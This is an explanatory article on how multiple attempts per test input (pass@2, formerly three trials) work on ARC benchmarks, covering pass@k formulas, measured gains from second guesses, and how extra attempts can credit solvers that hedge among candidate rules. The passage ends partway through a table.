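# Multiple attempts per test input on ARC-style benchmarks: what a correct answer shows when several guesses are allowed

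## What counts as an attempt on an ARC task, and why is more than one allowed?

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, is a collection of small visual puzzles that researchers use to test whether an AI system can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, introduced it in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Since 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded with Mike Knoop, has maintained the benchmark, run yearly contests on it and kept a public leaderboard of commercial models. The original puzzles now go by the name ARC-AGI-1. A harder set in the same format, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025. (ARC-AGI-3, the newest version, consists of interactive games and works differently.)

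On ARC tasks, a solver may submit two answers for each test input (three in the early years), and it earns full credit if any of them is right. A score of 50% under the current rule therefore means that at least one of the solver's two answers was right for half of the test inputs. This is a weaker result than getting half of them right with one answer each, and how much weaker depends on the tasks and on how the solver uses its second answer.

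### One task, from demonstrations to grade

ARC Prize's introduction to the format, the *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide*, includes a task in which every grid is two cells by two and numbers stand for colours. The task begins with three demonstrations, which are solved input-output pairs. In the first, the input has a 1 in the top left cell and nothing elsewhere, and the output is all 1s. In the second, the input has a 4 in the bottom left cell, and the output is all 4s. The third follows the same pattern with a 6. The solver then gets a test input, a new grid with an 8 in the bottom right cell, and has to produce the matching output, which is four 8s.

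Most real tasks are much larger. Grids can be up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, and a typical task has about three demonstrations and one test input, though some have two or more test inputs. The solver isn't told the size of the output, so it has to choose the height and width as well as fill in every cell. The grader accepts only a grid that matches the answer key in size and in every cell, so a single wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong.

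Blind guessing is hopeless on an ARC task, because even a solver that knew the output was three cells by three would face a billion possible grids. An extra try therefore helps only a solver that has already narrowed the answer down to a few candidates, whereas on a multiple-choice question it also helps people who have no idea of the answer.

An attempt is one predicted output that the solver submits for grading against the answer key. A sample is one output, or one program for producing outputs, that the solver generates internally, whether or not it is submitted. A solver can generate thousands of samples on a task and still make only two attempts. Pass@1, or single-attempt accuracy, is the share of test inputs that a solver answers correctly when it has one attempt. Pass@k is the share for which at least one of k attempts is correct. The usual ARC measure is pass@2.

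The word "attempt" also has a looser meaning in this literature. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) defines an attempt in its study of human testers as any view of a task that lasted longer than five seconds. Someone who looked at a puzzle for ten seconds and moved on had made an attempt without submitting anything. The study's success rates "per attempt" are therefore not pass@1 figures.

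A solver gets two attempts at each test input, but it is less clear what one correct output earns, because the foundation has published two different answers. Under Chollet's original rule, a solver had to produce the exact output for every test input in a task to get any credit. *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence v2 (ARC-AGI-2)*, ARC Prize's notes for the current task files, keeps that definition of solving a task. The 2024 contest rules from Kaggle, the website that hosts the contests, instead gave one point for each test output that either prediction matched, then divided the total by the number of test outputs. This is according to ironbar's *Business Understanding*, which copied out the rules while ironbar was preparing an entry. The 2026 wording, in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, is inconsistent, because a match scores 1 "for that task" but the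 final score is an average over all test outputs. That average makes sense only if credit goes to test inputs, as in the 2024 rules, so contest scores are best read as scores per test input.

A score can change by several points depending on whether credit is given for each test input or only for whole tasks. Of the candidate tasks that Chollet and colleagues tested on people for ARC-AGI-2, 68% had one test input, 29% had two, 3% had three, and a handful had four. On that mix, a solver that gets each test input right half the time, independently, would score 50% by test input and about 42% if a task counts only when every test input is right. Assuming independence exaggerates the gap, because a solver that has worked out a task's rule will usually get all of that task's test inputs right.

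Neither unit requires the same attempt to be correct on every test input in a task. On a task with two test inputs, a solver can get credit for its first attempt on one and its second attempt on the other, even if the two outputs came from different rules.

### From three attempts to two

In the 2019 design, a test-taker, human or machine, had three trials for each test input and learned after each one whether it was correct. Chollet explained in a footnote that three trials would be enough to cover tasks that "may be slightly ambiguous" and mechanical errors in entering the grid. Such errors are mostly a problem for people, who have to colour the cells one by one with a mouse.

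Chollet had other uses for the trials too. Later in the paper, he sketched how a successful ARC solver might work. It would search for short programs, keep those that turn every demonstration input into its output, rank them by simplicity or likelihood, and run the top three on the test input. Each trial would test a different candidate program, so using the trials for different guesses was part of the benchmark from the start. In a list of the benchmark's weaknesses, he also noted that real problem-solving often means forming a hypothesis and testing it, which the three trials permitted "to an extent". He still found the format too limiting and suggested a different test that would score solvers by how much feedback they needed.

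There is less room for hypothesis testing across trials than this suggests. The only feedback is "correct" or "incorrect", and a solver can't use it on a task with one test input. The second trial matters only if the first fails, so the solver can choose its second answer in advance by assuming the first is wrong. People may still benefit, because hearing "incorrect" makes them look again at a puzzle they thought they had finished. On tasks with several test inputs, the feedback helps any test-taker, since a success on the first input is evidence about which rule to apply to the next. The contests give no feedback between attempts. An entry predicts "exactly 2 outputs" for every test input and submits both, so the contests keep only the ranked list of candidates from the original idea.

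The first Kaggle contest, in 2020, kept the limit at three predictions. The limit fell to two sometime between then and June 11, 2024, when the foundation opened ARC Prize 2024. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) states the two-attempt rule in one sentence of its introduction, without mentioning the earlier limit, and *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) repeats that sentence. The reason for the change is hard to find. The foundation has publicly explained why solvers get two attempts instead of one, but that explanation would justify three equally well.

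The old rule has not quite disappeared. In the notes to the ARC-AGI-2 task files, the section on what counts as success allows two trials per test input, and a few paragraphs further down a leftover sentence still allows three. (People who practise in the browser version of the puzzles can try as often as they like. ARC Prize does not enforce the limit there.)

The change also makes a well-known trend line harder to interpret. The contests from 2020 to 2024 all used the same 100 private tasks, and the 2024 contest report plots the best scores on them as one series, from 20.6% in 2020 to 55.5% in 2024. The 2020 entry was allowed three predictions per test input and the 2024 entry only two, so if anything the line understates the improvement.

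### The case for a second attempt

ARC Prize (2025) explained pass@2 in the post that launched ARC-AGI-2. Some tasks have "explicit ambiguity" and take two guesses to settle. The second guess also allows for unintended ambiguity and mistakes in the dataset. The foundation said it was more confident in the quality of the new tasks than of the old ones, because it had tested the new ones on people under controlled conditions. The post doesn't mention Chollet's other original reason, which was that a test-taker might make a slip when entering a grid.

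An invented task shows what ambiguity does to a solver. Each input is a row of three cells and each output is a single cell. The demonstrations are:

- red, red, blue gives red
- green, yellow, green gives green
- orange, orange, grey gives orange

The test input is blue, red, red. The answer is red if the rule is to keep the most common colour, and blue if the rule is to keep the leftmost colour. Both rules reproduce all three demonstrations, and neither is clearly simpler, but the answer key contains only one output. A solver that understands the task as well as possible therefore has an even chance of success with one attempt. With two, it can submit both colours and be certain of success.

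A second attempt is clearly fair for a task like this. But it's odd for a benchmark to include such tasks on purpose, since the designer could remove the ambiguity with one more demonstration (for example, yellow, blue, blue gives blue). Including them is also hard to reconcile with the foundation's own description of the format. In both contest reports, Chollet and colleagues write that the output "should be fully inferable" from the input, in the same paragraph that grants the two attempts. If that were true of every task, no task would need a second guess to resolve an ambiguity. Perhaps the designers have in mind milder cases, where most people lean towards one reading but a reasonable minority picks another, though the launch post doesn't give an example.

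Dataset mistakes are a weaker reason to allow a second attempt. If the answer key has a wrong cell, a solver that has found the rule will produce the right grid and be marked wrong, and a second attempt helps only if the solver happens to reproduce the error. A mistake in a demonstration is a better reason, because there may then be two sensible outputs, one that follows the stray cell and one that ignores it. Chollet and colleagues report finding small inconsistencies, a cell here or there, in a handful of demonstrations while checking ARC-AGI-2. They report that they corrected the errors they found, and that testers had known to disregard them and could still solve the test inputs, so these mistakes did not make a second attempt necessary.

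That leaves ambiguity as the serious reason for extra attempts, but it justifies them only on ambiguous tasks, and the foundation allows them on every task. If the ambiguity is deliberate, a more precise remedy is to list both outputs in the answer key, accept either, and give everyone one attempt. This doesn't work for unintended ambiguity, because nobody has noticed it, whereas a second attempt on every task is an easy safeguard wherever the defects are. I think that's the best defence of the policy, but it depends on how common the defects are, which nobody has estimated. The policy also makes scores harder to interpret. Suppose a task's demonstrations single out one rule, but a solver fails to check them carefully and is left with two candidates. It gets the same second attempt as a solver facing a true tie, and the grader credits both in the same way.

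The case for allowing more than one attempt is stronger if ambiguous tasks are common. Let $a$ be the share of test inputs that have two equally good outputs, only one of which is in the key. With a single attempt, an ideal solver gets half of those right on average, so its expected score is $1 - a/2$. If one test input in ten were like this, the solver would score 95% on average. The contests set their grand-prize target at 85%, and an ideal single-attempt solver would on average fall short of it once $a$ passed 30%. A second attempt brings the expected score back to 100% if all the ties are two-way. On inputs with three equally good outputs, an ideal solver with two attempts would still get only two thirds right on average.

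No one seems to have counted the ambiguous tasks. The launch post that announces the "explicit ambiguity" gives no number, and the human testing behind ARC-AGI-2 could not easily have supplied one. A task was kept only if at least two people each solved one or more of its test inputs within two attempts. This filter removes tasks that are too vague for people to solve, but a task with two good answers passes easily, because anyone who sees both readings can submit both.

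A low success rate among testers would not show that a task is ambiguous either, since a puzzle that half of them fail may have two good answers or may simply be hard. Counting ambiguous tasks would require examining the wrong answers. If the failed first answers on a task were scattered across different grids, the task would probably be hard. If many testers gave the same alternative grid, someone would have to decide whether it was a common mistake or a legitimate reading of the puzzle.

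### Two runs and two chosen outputs

People use "pass@2" for two rather different practices. One is asking a model the same question twice, and the other is letting a solver consider many candidates and pick two.

The ARC Prize Foundation tests commercial models on its leaderboard with open-source code. In ARC Prize's *Testing systems with ARC-AGI* (2024), one setting fixes the number of attempts per test input, and a separate setting controls retries when a call to the model's provider fails. These retries happen within an attempt, so a dropped connection does not use one up. Under the foundation's testing policy, a model receives the task and returns a grid, with no tools and no surrounding software to help it compare answers. The policy also specifies a single run, meaning one pass through the whole test set with both attempts included, and no averaging across runs.

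For repeated sampling of this kind there is a standard formula, which NVIDIA, the chip maker, includes in the documentation of its evaluation software. Draw $n$ samples on a problem and let $c$ be the number that are correct. Then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the probability that $k$ samples, drawn at random from the $n$, are all wrong. With eight samples of which three are correct, pass@1 is 3/8, or 37.5%, and pass@2 is 1 − 10/28, or about 64%. Because the formula assumes a random draw, it describes a solver that does not choose among its samples.

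Contest entries usually choose which outputs to submit. Berman's *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* describes an entry to the foundation's 2024 leaderboard for systems with internet access. A language model writes many Python functions for a task. The system runs each one on the demonstrations, scores it by how well it reproduces the known outputs, and uses the better functions as starting points for revisions. At the end, it submits the outputs of its two best functions. This matches Chollet's 2019 sketch, except that it submits two candidates instead of three. The formula does not apply because the system selects the two outputs and never submits the others for grading.

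The labels have not always distinguished these cases. In the leaderboard table of the 2024 contest report, Chollet and colleagues labeled the directly prompted commercial models "pass@1" and listed them below entries like Berman's, which have no such label. In its March 2025 launch post, ARC Prize reported every score as pass@2, for both models and contest entries. The number of attempts was then the same for all of them, but the attempts still differed in kind.

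A second attempt fully makes up for an ambiguous task only when the solver deliberately submits two different answers. In the example with the row of three cells, a solver that notices both rules and submits red and blue is certain to be right. A model that picks red or blue at random on each attempt repeats its first answer half the time, so its chance of success is 75%. A model that always gives the same answer stays at 50%. Such repetition is plausible in practice, because the sample configuration in the foundation's testing code sets the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. At that setting, two calls will tend to return the same grid.

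## How much can a second or third attempt add to a score?

In four sets of ARC results that include both scores, pass@2 is between 1.5 and 5.4 percentage points higher than pass@1. But in principle, a solver that scores 40% with one attempt could score anywhere from 40% to 80% with two, depending on how its chance of success varies between test inputs and how its second attempt relates to its first.

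### From one test input to a whole benchmark

Suppose a solver has the same probability $p$ of getting a particular test input right on every attempt, and the attempts are independent, so that a failure on one doesn't change the odds on the next. The solver fails $k$ times in a row with probability $(1-p)^k$. Its chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With two attempts this comes to $2p-p^2$, so the second attempt adds $p(1-p)$, the probability that the first attempt is wrong and the second is right. This gain is largest, 25 points, when $p$ is 0.5, and it is zero when $p$ is 0 or 1. A third attempt adds $p(1-p)^2$, which is never more than the second attempt adds and peaks at about 15 points when $p$ is one third.

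In practice, $p$ can vary widely between problems in the same test. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced Codex, an OpenAI model that writes programs, and tested it on 164 programming problems. They print three of the problems, on which a single sample is correct with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. By the formula, a second attempt adds 9 points on the easiest problem, 14 points on the middle one and half a point on the hardest.

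A benchmark score is an average over inputs like these. Let $m$ be the mean of $p$ over all the test inputs, which is the same thing as pass@1, and let $v$ be the variance of $p$, a measure of how widely it is spread. The average of $p^2$ is $m^2+v$, so

$$\text{pass@}2 = 2m - m^2 - v$$

The gain over pass@1 is $m-m^2-v$, which is the average of $p(1-p)$. For a given pass@1, the gain is therefore largest when every input is equally hard for the solver, and it shrinks as the spread grows. Here are three imaginary solvers with the same pass@1:

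| Chance of success per attempt | Variance | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 on every input | 0 | 40% | 64% | 78.4% |
| 0.7 on half the inputs, 0.1 on the other half | 0.09 | 40% | 55% | 62.2% |
| 1 on 40% of the inputs, 0 on the rest | 0.24 | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Pass@1 alone does not determine pass@2. Two solvers can both score 40% with one attempt and be 24 points apart with two. A second attempt helps a solver that sometimes fails on inputs it is able to solve. It adds nothing for a solver that always gets the same 40% of inputs right, although many people would consider that solver more dependable.

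The spread also explains why the gains shrink with more attempts. On a single input, each further attempt multiplies the chance of total failure by the same factor, $1-p$. Across a benchmark, the early attempts solve the easy inputs and leave the hard ones, so the average failure rate falls more and more slowly. Codex solved 28.8% of its problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100. If all the problems had been equally hard for it, 14 independent samples would have been enough to solve 99% of them.

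*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) and *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) both analyze the curve for large $k$, where its shape depends on how many problems have a $p$ close to zero. If the density of such problems follows a power law, so does the curve. This helps people who plan to draw thousands of samples, but it has little bearing on two or three attempts, because different inputs matter at the two ends of the curve. For the hardest of the three Codex problems, a second attempt raises the chance of success by only half a percentage point, but 100 attempts give a 39% chance. The gain from a second attempt on ARC comes mainly from inputs that the solver gets right about half the time.

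### When the second attempt depends on the first

Attempts on ARC are often not independent, though assuming they are is convenient. Either way, pass@2 equals the first attempt's success rate plus the share of test inputs on which the first attempt is wrong and the second is right. If the two attempts are always identical, the second adds nothing to the score.

Thoms, Veldkamp and colleagues (2023) tested a solver under the old three-attempt rule in *Solving ARC visual analogies with neural embeddings and vector arithmetic*. The solver encoded each grid as a list of numbers, found the change from input to output by subtraction, and applied the same change to the test input. The basic version always returned the same grid for the same task, so they added some randomness to the encoding step to make the three attempts vary. The solver got 8 of the 400 public evaluation tasks right. They counted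 only the first test input of each task and resized every prediction to the correct dimensions, which an ARC solver normally has to work out for itself. They report no single-attempt score alongside this result, so it's unclear how many of the successes came from the added randomness.

A solver can make sure that its two outputs differ instead of relying on random variation. Two different grids can't both match the answer key, so pass@2 is then the sum of the two outputs' success rates. If the solver submits the output with the higher success rate first, pass@2 can be at most twice pass@1. Likewise, with three different outputs, pass@3 can be at most three times pass@1.

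Two independent attempts always score less than double what one attempt scores. The shortfall is the $m^2+v$ in the formula above, which is the share of inputs on which both attempts are right, so the second adds nothing to the score. For the imaginary solver with a 0.4 chance on every input, the shortfall is 16 points, which makes the score 64% instead of 80%.

Avoiding repeated guesses helps more when a solver tends to make the same mistake again. Suppose a solver produces the correct grid in 60% of its samples on some input and one particular wrong grid in the other 40%. Two independent attempts succeed 84% of the time. If the solver keeps sampling until it has two different grids, it always succeeds, because it produces only those two grids. But if its wrong samples are scattered over thousands of grids that rarely recur, discarding repeats leaves the success rate at about 84%.

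Developers can also trade the accuracy of each attempt for variety among attempts. Chen and colleagues varied the temperature of a mid-sized Codex model and found that the best setting was 0.2 for one sample per problem and 0.8 for 100. More randomness made each sample less reliable, but the samples covered more possibilities, and pass@k requires only one success. The same trade-off exists with two attempts, presumably in a much milder form. If a developer tunes a solver for pass@2, its first attempt may succeed less often than if they had tuned it for a single attempt.

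### Estimating pass@k from samples

Researchers can't observe $p$ directly, so they estimate pass@k from a limited number of samples. The formula for repeated sampling in NVIDIA's evaluation software comes from the Codex paper. Chen and colleagues generated $n$ samples per problem (200 in their tests), applied the formula to each problem and averaged the results. If the samples are independent, any group of $k$ is entirely wrong with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the fraction that the formula subtracts from 1 also averages $(1-p)^k$. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning neither too high nor too low on average, for any $n$ of at least $k$.

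Suppose a model produces five samples for a test input and two of them are correct. There are ten ways to pick a pair from the five samples, and in three of those pairs both samples are wrong. The estimate of pass@2 is therefore 70%, compared with 40% for pass@1.

Chen and colleagues show that putting the 40% straight into $1-(1-p)^2$, which gives 64%, consistently underestimates the two-attempt score. The formula amounts to drawing the pair with replacement, so the same sample can be drawn twice, and a repeated sample adds nothing. For two attempts, the shortfall averages $p(1-p)/n$, where $n$ is the number of samples per input. This is negligible with 200 samples, but with only two it is half of the second attempt's true gain.

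The most obvious method is to draw exactly $k$ samples and record whether any is right, as ARC scoring does with two attempts. This estimate is also unbiased, but it is noisier than one that uses more samples and averages over many possible pairs. With only two samples, each input contributes either a 0 or a 1, so a lucky pair counts as a full success.

The difference is considerable on a benchmark as small as ARC-AGI-2, whose public evaluation set has 120 tasks with 172 test inputs, according to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026). Suppose a model has a 0.4 chance of solving each input on each attempt. With one pair of attempts per input, its pass@2 score has a standard error of about 3.7 points, so it typically misses the true value by roughly that much. With five samples per input and the formula, the standard error is about 2.1 points. Real solvers are more consistent, and their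 scores vary less from run to run. But the gain from a second attempt is often only a few points, so a single run can easily misjudge it. Extra samples also don't reduce the error that comes from testing on only 120 of all the tasks a designer might have written.

Anyone can roughly estimate the gain from a second attempt for commercial models. According to ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy*, the foundation publishes model outputs and individual task scores for the public tasks on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. If the two attempts per input are interchangeable, then by Chen and colleagues' formula, pass@1 is the average success rate of the two attempts, and the gain is half the share of inputs on which exactly one attempt is right. If a model got both attempts right on 50% of the inputs and exactly one right on another 8%, its pass@2 would be 58%, its pass@1 would be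 54%, and the second attempt would add 4 points. Averaging the two attempts gives a better estimate of pass@1 than counting only those labelled "first", because it uses twice as much data.

An estimate like this from the public tasks might not carry over to the hidden ones. The public answers are online, and a model that has memorised an answer will give it on nearly every attempt. For those inputs $p$ is close to 1, so a second attempt adds almost nothing. If a model was trained on many of the public answers, its gain from a second attempt could be larger on the hidden tasks.

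### Measured gains on ARC

The fullest set of measurements is in Liao and Gu (2025), *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*. Their system, CompressARC, is a tiny neural network trained from scratch on each puzzle alone. It saves the grids it produces during training and ranks them, mainly by how often each one came up. Liao and Gu tested it on both public sets of ARC-AGI-1, which have 400 puzzles each, and recorded how often the correct grid was among the top 1, 2, 5, 10, 100 and 1,000.

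*Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (Wang and Reid, 2026) gives similar figures for two networks of about seven million parameters on the 400 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1, which have 419 test inputs. One is the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which improves an answer by passing it repeatedly through the same small network. The other is a hybrid that replaces some of TRM's components with Mamba-2, a design that processes its input in sequence. Each network answers about 880 versions of each test input, altered by rotation, reflection or recolouring. The system then reverses the alterations and ranks the resulting grids by number of votes.

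| Solver | ARC-AGI-1 set (400 tasks each) | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@5 | pass@1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC (Liao and Gu) | public training | 30.25% | 34.75% | 38.25% | 52.75% |
| CompressARC (Liao and Gu) | public evaluation | 18.50% | 20.00% | 24.25% | 33.75% |
| TRM (Wang and Reid) | public evaluation | 40.75% | 43.88% | 49.25% | 65.50% |
| Mamba-2 hybrid (Wang and Reid) | public evaluation | 40.50% | 45.88% | 51.88% | 69.75% |

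In all four rows, $k$ is a position in a ranking. Neri, Gaeta and colleagues (2026) define it this way for TRM and its relatives in *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1*, where $k$ counts distinct ranked candidates and pass@1 is the success rate of the top one. Their own runs used far less computing power than the published ones and solved almost nothing, so they provide no useful curve. The formula for independent attempts doesn't apply to a ranking, but the limit for different outputs does, and all four gains are far below it. TRM rose from 40.75% to 43.88%, whereas doubling would have taken it to 81.5%.

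A second guess rarely helps these solvers when the first is wrong. On the evaluation set, CompressARC's second guess is right in about one in 54 of these cases, TRM's in about one in 19, and the hybrid's in about one in 11. These solvers have already pooled hundreds of outputs to choose their first answer, so pass@1 already includes much of the benefit of trying repeatedly. A solver that submitted two raw samples instead would probably have a lower pass@1 and gain more from its second attempt.

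TRM and the hybrid are a quarter of a point apart on the first answer (pass@1), but the hybrid leads by two points when either of two answers can count (pass@2). Wang and Reid attribute this to how the votes are distributed. TRM's top candidate gets 41.1% of its votes, compared with 32.9% for the hybrid's. The hybrid also produces more distinct grids per puzzle, about 340 compared with 267. They argue that a flatter vote leaves more room on hard inputs for the correct grid to come second or third behind a popular wrong one, while a concentrated vote is better at putting the correct grid first on easy inputs.

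To check this, they divided the test inputs by the share of votes for the correct grid, averaged over both models. The hybrid led by 4.9 points at pass@5 on the 246 hard inputs, and TRM led by 4.6 points at pass@1 on the 173 easy ones. This fits the explanation, but the check is partly circular because the votes that define "hard" and "easy" also determine the scores.

The two-point lead is fragile because it amounts to only about eight tasks out of 400. The hybrid was ahead at pass@2 through most of training, which is somewhat reassuring, but successive snapshots of the same network are not independent tests.

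Liao and Gu recorded CompressARC's scores at several stages of learning, and these show that a small gain can be unstable. On the evaluation set, the second guess added 3.75 points after 1,250 steps, 3.25 after 1,500, and 1.5 after 2,000, where Liao and Gu stopped. Between 1,500 and 2,000 steps, pass@1 rose by a quarter of a point (one task), while pass@2 fell by one and a half points (six tasks). The 1.5 in the table is therefore at the low end of this solver's gains from a second guess.

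None of the four rows includes pass@3, but the neighbouring columns put bounds on it. The third, fourth and fifth places in TRM's ranking together add about 5.4 points. If each place adds no more than the one before it, a third attempt would have added at least 1.8 points, a third of that total, and at most 3.1, the gain from the second. The same reasoning gives 2.0 to 5.4 points for the hybrid, 1.2 to 3.5 for CompressARC on the training set, and about 1.5 for CompressARC on the evaluation set. For solvers like these, the change from three attempts to two would have lowered scores by a few points at most.

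Answers from separate runs can differ more than the top two answers in one run's ranking. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, a blog post about a small transformer trained from scratch, reports 44% on the public evaluation set. It also reports 55% when counting a task as solved if any of several runs solved it. That is an 11-point gain for a model whose individual runs are no better than TRM's. The post doesn't give the number of runs or explain whether they all used the same settings, so the 55% can't be matched to a particular $k$. Obtaining that score also requires the answer key, since a contestant would have to choose two outputs from all those runs without knowing which were right.

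All of these measurements come from small, specialised networks on ARC-AGI-1. They are a poor guide to the large commercial models at the top of the leaderboard, which return a grid without first ranking hundreds of candidates. Such models could gain more from a second call than TRM gains from its second-ranked answer if their output is random enough, but almost nothing at a temperature of zero.

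### The price of a second attempt

TRM and CompressARC need no extra computation for a second answer, because the ranking already contains it. A language model has to generate its second answer from the beginning, and the contests limit computing time. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* calculates how much an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, can generate within that limit on ARC-AGI-2. An entry has 12 hours on four graphics processors to attempt 240 hidden tasks, which contain about 340 test inputs. At roughly 490 tokens (word fragments) per second, the model can generate about 62,000 tokens per input. That is enough for one long attempt at every input, but not for a second of the same length.

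An entrant with a model like this has to choose between one long attempt and two shorter ones. If a long attempt succeeds with probability 0.4 on every input, two independent short attempts do better as long as each succeeds more than 22.5% of the time, so the model could lose almost half its accuracy to the shorter limit and still score higher. But if the model always solves some inputs and never solves others, a second attempt adds nothing and can't recover any accuracy lost by shortening the first. Most solvers are somewhere in between. If the second attempt adds only the 1.5 to 5.4 points measured on ARC-AGI-1, switching to two shorter attempts raises the score only if single-attempt accuracy falls by less than that.

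## How can extra attempts reward a solver that does not have the rule?

A solver can get an ARC test input right without settling on the intended rule, the transformation that the task's designer had in mind. If it cannot choose between two outputs, it can submit both. If one is correct, it earns the same credit as a solver that finds the rule, makes a mistake on its first attempt and produces the correct grid on its second. The score does not distinguish between these cases.

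### Guessing from a short list

Blind guessing is hopeless on ARC, but extra attempts can reward a solver that has used the demonstrations to narrow the answer to a few plausible outputs and can't tell which is right.

Suppose that $m$ remaining outputs look equally plausible and exactly one is correct. A solver that submits $k$ different ones succeeds with probability $k/m$. With four candidates, its success rate rises from 25% with one attempt to 50% with two and 75% with three, even though it understands the task no better.

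To see what this does to a benchmark score, imagine a solver that has the intended rule on half of the test inputs and always gets those right on its first attempt. On the other half, it picks at random from four plausible outputs. Its score with $k$ attempts is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{k}{4}$$

Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the solver had the rule on an input, given that it succeeded there. This is the share of all inputs on which it had the rule and succeeded, divided by the share on which it succeeded for any reason:

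$$P(\text{rule}\mid\text{success}) = \frac{\frac{1}{2}\cdot 1}{\frac{1}{2}\cdot 1+\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{k}{4}} = \frac{4}{4+k}$$

| Attempts | Successes from the rule | Successes from guessing | Score | Chance that a success reflects the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 12.5% | 62.5% | 80% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 75% | 67% |
| 3 | 50% | 37.5% | 87.5% | 57% |

In this example, every success that the extra attempts add comes from guessing. Real solvers also make slips, and a second attempt that corrects a slip is evidence that the solver has the rule.

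These numbers are illustrative and probably exaggerate the problem. The second attempt adds 12.5 points here, more than twice the largest gain in the ARC-AGI-1 results described earlier, where Wang and Reid's Mamba-2 hybrid rose from 40.5% to 45.9%. If that whole 5.4-point gain came from guessing among equally plausible outputs, another 5.4 points of the first-attempt score must also have come from luck, and only 35.1% from the rule. The chance that a success reflects the rule would then fall from 86.7% with one attempt to 76.5% with two. The real figures could be higher, since some of the second-ranked grids may come from the intended rule. They could also be lower, since likelier guesses are ranked first and luck may therefore add more to the first attempt than to the second.

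### Three routes to undeserved credit

A solver can earn credit in three ways without having settled on the intended rule. It may have an unintended rule that also fits all the demonstrations and happens to give the right output on this test input. It may hedge by submitting the outputs of different candidate rules as separate attempts. Or the task may have so few possible outputs that the solver hardly needs a rule.

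An unintended rule can produce the correct output. In the invented task from earlier, where a row of three cells becomes a single cell, both "keep the most common colour" and "keep the leftmost colour" fit the demonstrations. If the test input is yellow, yellow, green, both rules give yellow, so a solver with the wrong one gets full credit. This can happen with a single attempt, but each extra attempt lets the solver try another rule that might give the correct output.

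In *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning*, Bober-Irizar and Banerjee (2024) define a "Class 3" error as a rule that fits the demonstrations but fails on the test input. They adapted DreamCoder, a system that writes short programs and checks them against examples, and ran it on the 800 public ARC-AGI-1 tasks with up to three predictions per test input. It found programs that fitted every demonstration on 98 tasks and solved 88 of them. They report an error rate of 1.25%, but this is the ten failures divided by all 800 tasks, including about 700 for which DreamCoder found no fitting program. Among tasks with a fitting program, the failure rate was about 10% overall and 22% (5 out of 23) in the harder half of the 800 tasks.

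In those ten failures, the test inputs exposed a wrong rule. Any wrong rules that happened to produce the right grid are among the 88 successes, and finding them requires reading the programs. Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) make the same point in *The ConceptARC Benchmark* about an ARC task that involves counting and comparing quantities. A solver that gets the task's one test input right may have used another strategy, so its success doesn't show that it can count.

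The ConceptARC benchmark has 160 tasks, ten for each of 16 concepts such as "copy" or "inside and outside". Testing showed that a few of the tasks allowed shortcuts. In some, for example, the correct output was the unchanged test input. Extra attempts make such a shortcut easier to try, because a solver with three attempts can submit a copy of the input without giving up its best guess, as it would have to with only one.

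In another ConceptARC task, a grey line divides each input grid into two halves. If the halves are identical, the output contains both, and if they differ, it contains only the left one. The task is meant to test whether a solver can recognise sameness. But a solver that notices the two kinds of output in the demonstrations can hedge by submitting both halves as one attempt and the left half as another, and it will be right every time without comparing the halves.

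Hedging is common among ARC solvers. Berman's system submits the outputs of its two best functions, so it hedges whenever those outputs differ. *The LLM ARChitect* describes a 2024 contest entry, built on a fine-tuned language model, that likewise predicts several candidate outputs and selects two.

A solver can also hedge without anyone planning it. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee gave OpenAI's GPT-4 three attempts per task, using the original grids, a version with rows and columns swapped, and a version rotated by 90 degrees. On the 400 harder tasks, it solved 15 from the original grids and 32 when any of the three attempts could count. Rotating a puzzle doesn't change its rule, so a solver with a firm grasp of the rule should give the same answer each time, apart from the rotation. GPT-4 got 17 of the 32 right only in an altered version. It may have found the rule in those versions, since it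 reads a grid as rows of text and can miss vertical patterns. But it didn't have to choose among its answers, because the grader, who knows the right answer, credited the best of the three. This is known as answer-key selection.

The simplest case is a task with few possible outputs. An ARC output grid can be a single cell, which has only ten possible colours. A solver that has only worked out the output size, guessing a different colour each time, will be right 10% of the time with one attempt, 20% with two and 30% with three. If it has also worked out that the output colour always appears in the input, and the test input has only two colours, two attempts guarantee success.

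Tasks with large grids can also have few plausible answers. In one of Chollet's example tasks, the input is a collection of objects and the correct output is the one that appears most often. A solver that limits its guesses to these objects, but has no rule for choosing among them, can submit them one by one. With four different objects, it has the same chance of success as the four-candidate guesser above.

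### Why more test inputs don't expose hedging

An unintended rule is unlikely to keep giving the right output by coincidence. If it matches the intended rule on half of all inputs, it will give the right output for one test input 50% of the time, but for three in a row only 12.5% of the time, assuming the coincidences are independent. A solver that guesses afresh for each input from a small set of outputs also becomes less likely to get every input right as the number of inputs grows.

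With two attempts per test input, a solver that can't tell which rule is intended can hedge by applying the same two rules to every input. Suppose four candidate rules fit the demonstrations, one of them is the intended rule, and they always give four different outputs. A solver that picks two of the rules at random has a 50% chance of including the intended one. If it does, one of its two outputs will be right on every input, however many there are.

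| Solver | Passes 1 test input | Passes 2 out of 2 | Passes 3 out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unintended rule, right on half of all inputs | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
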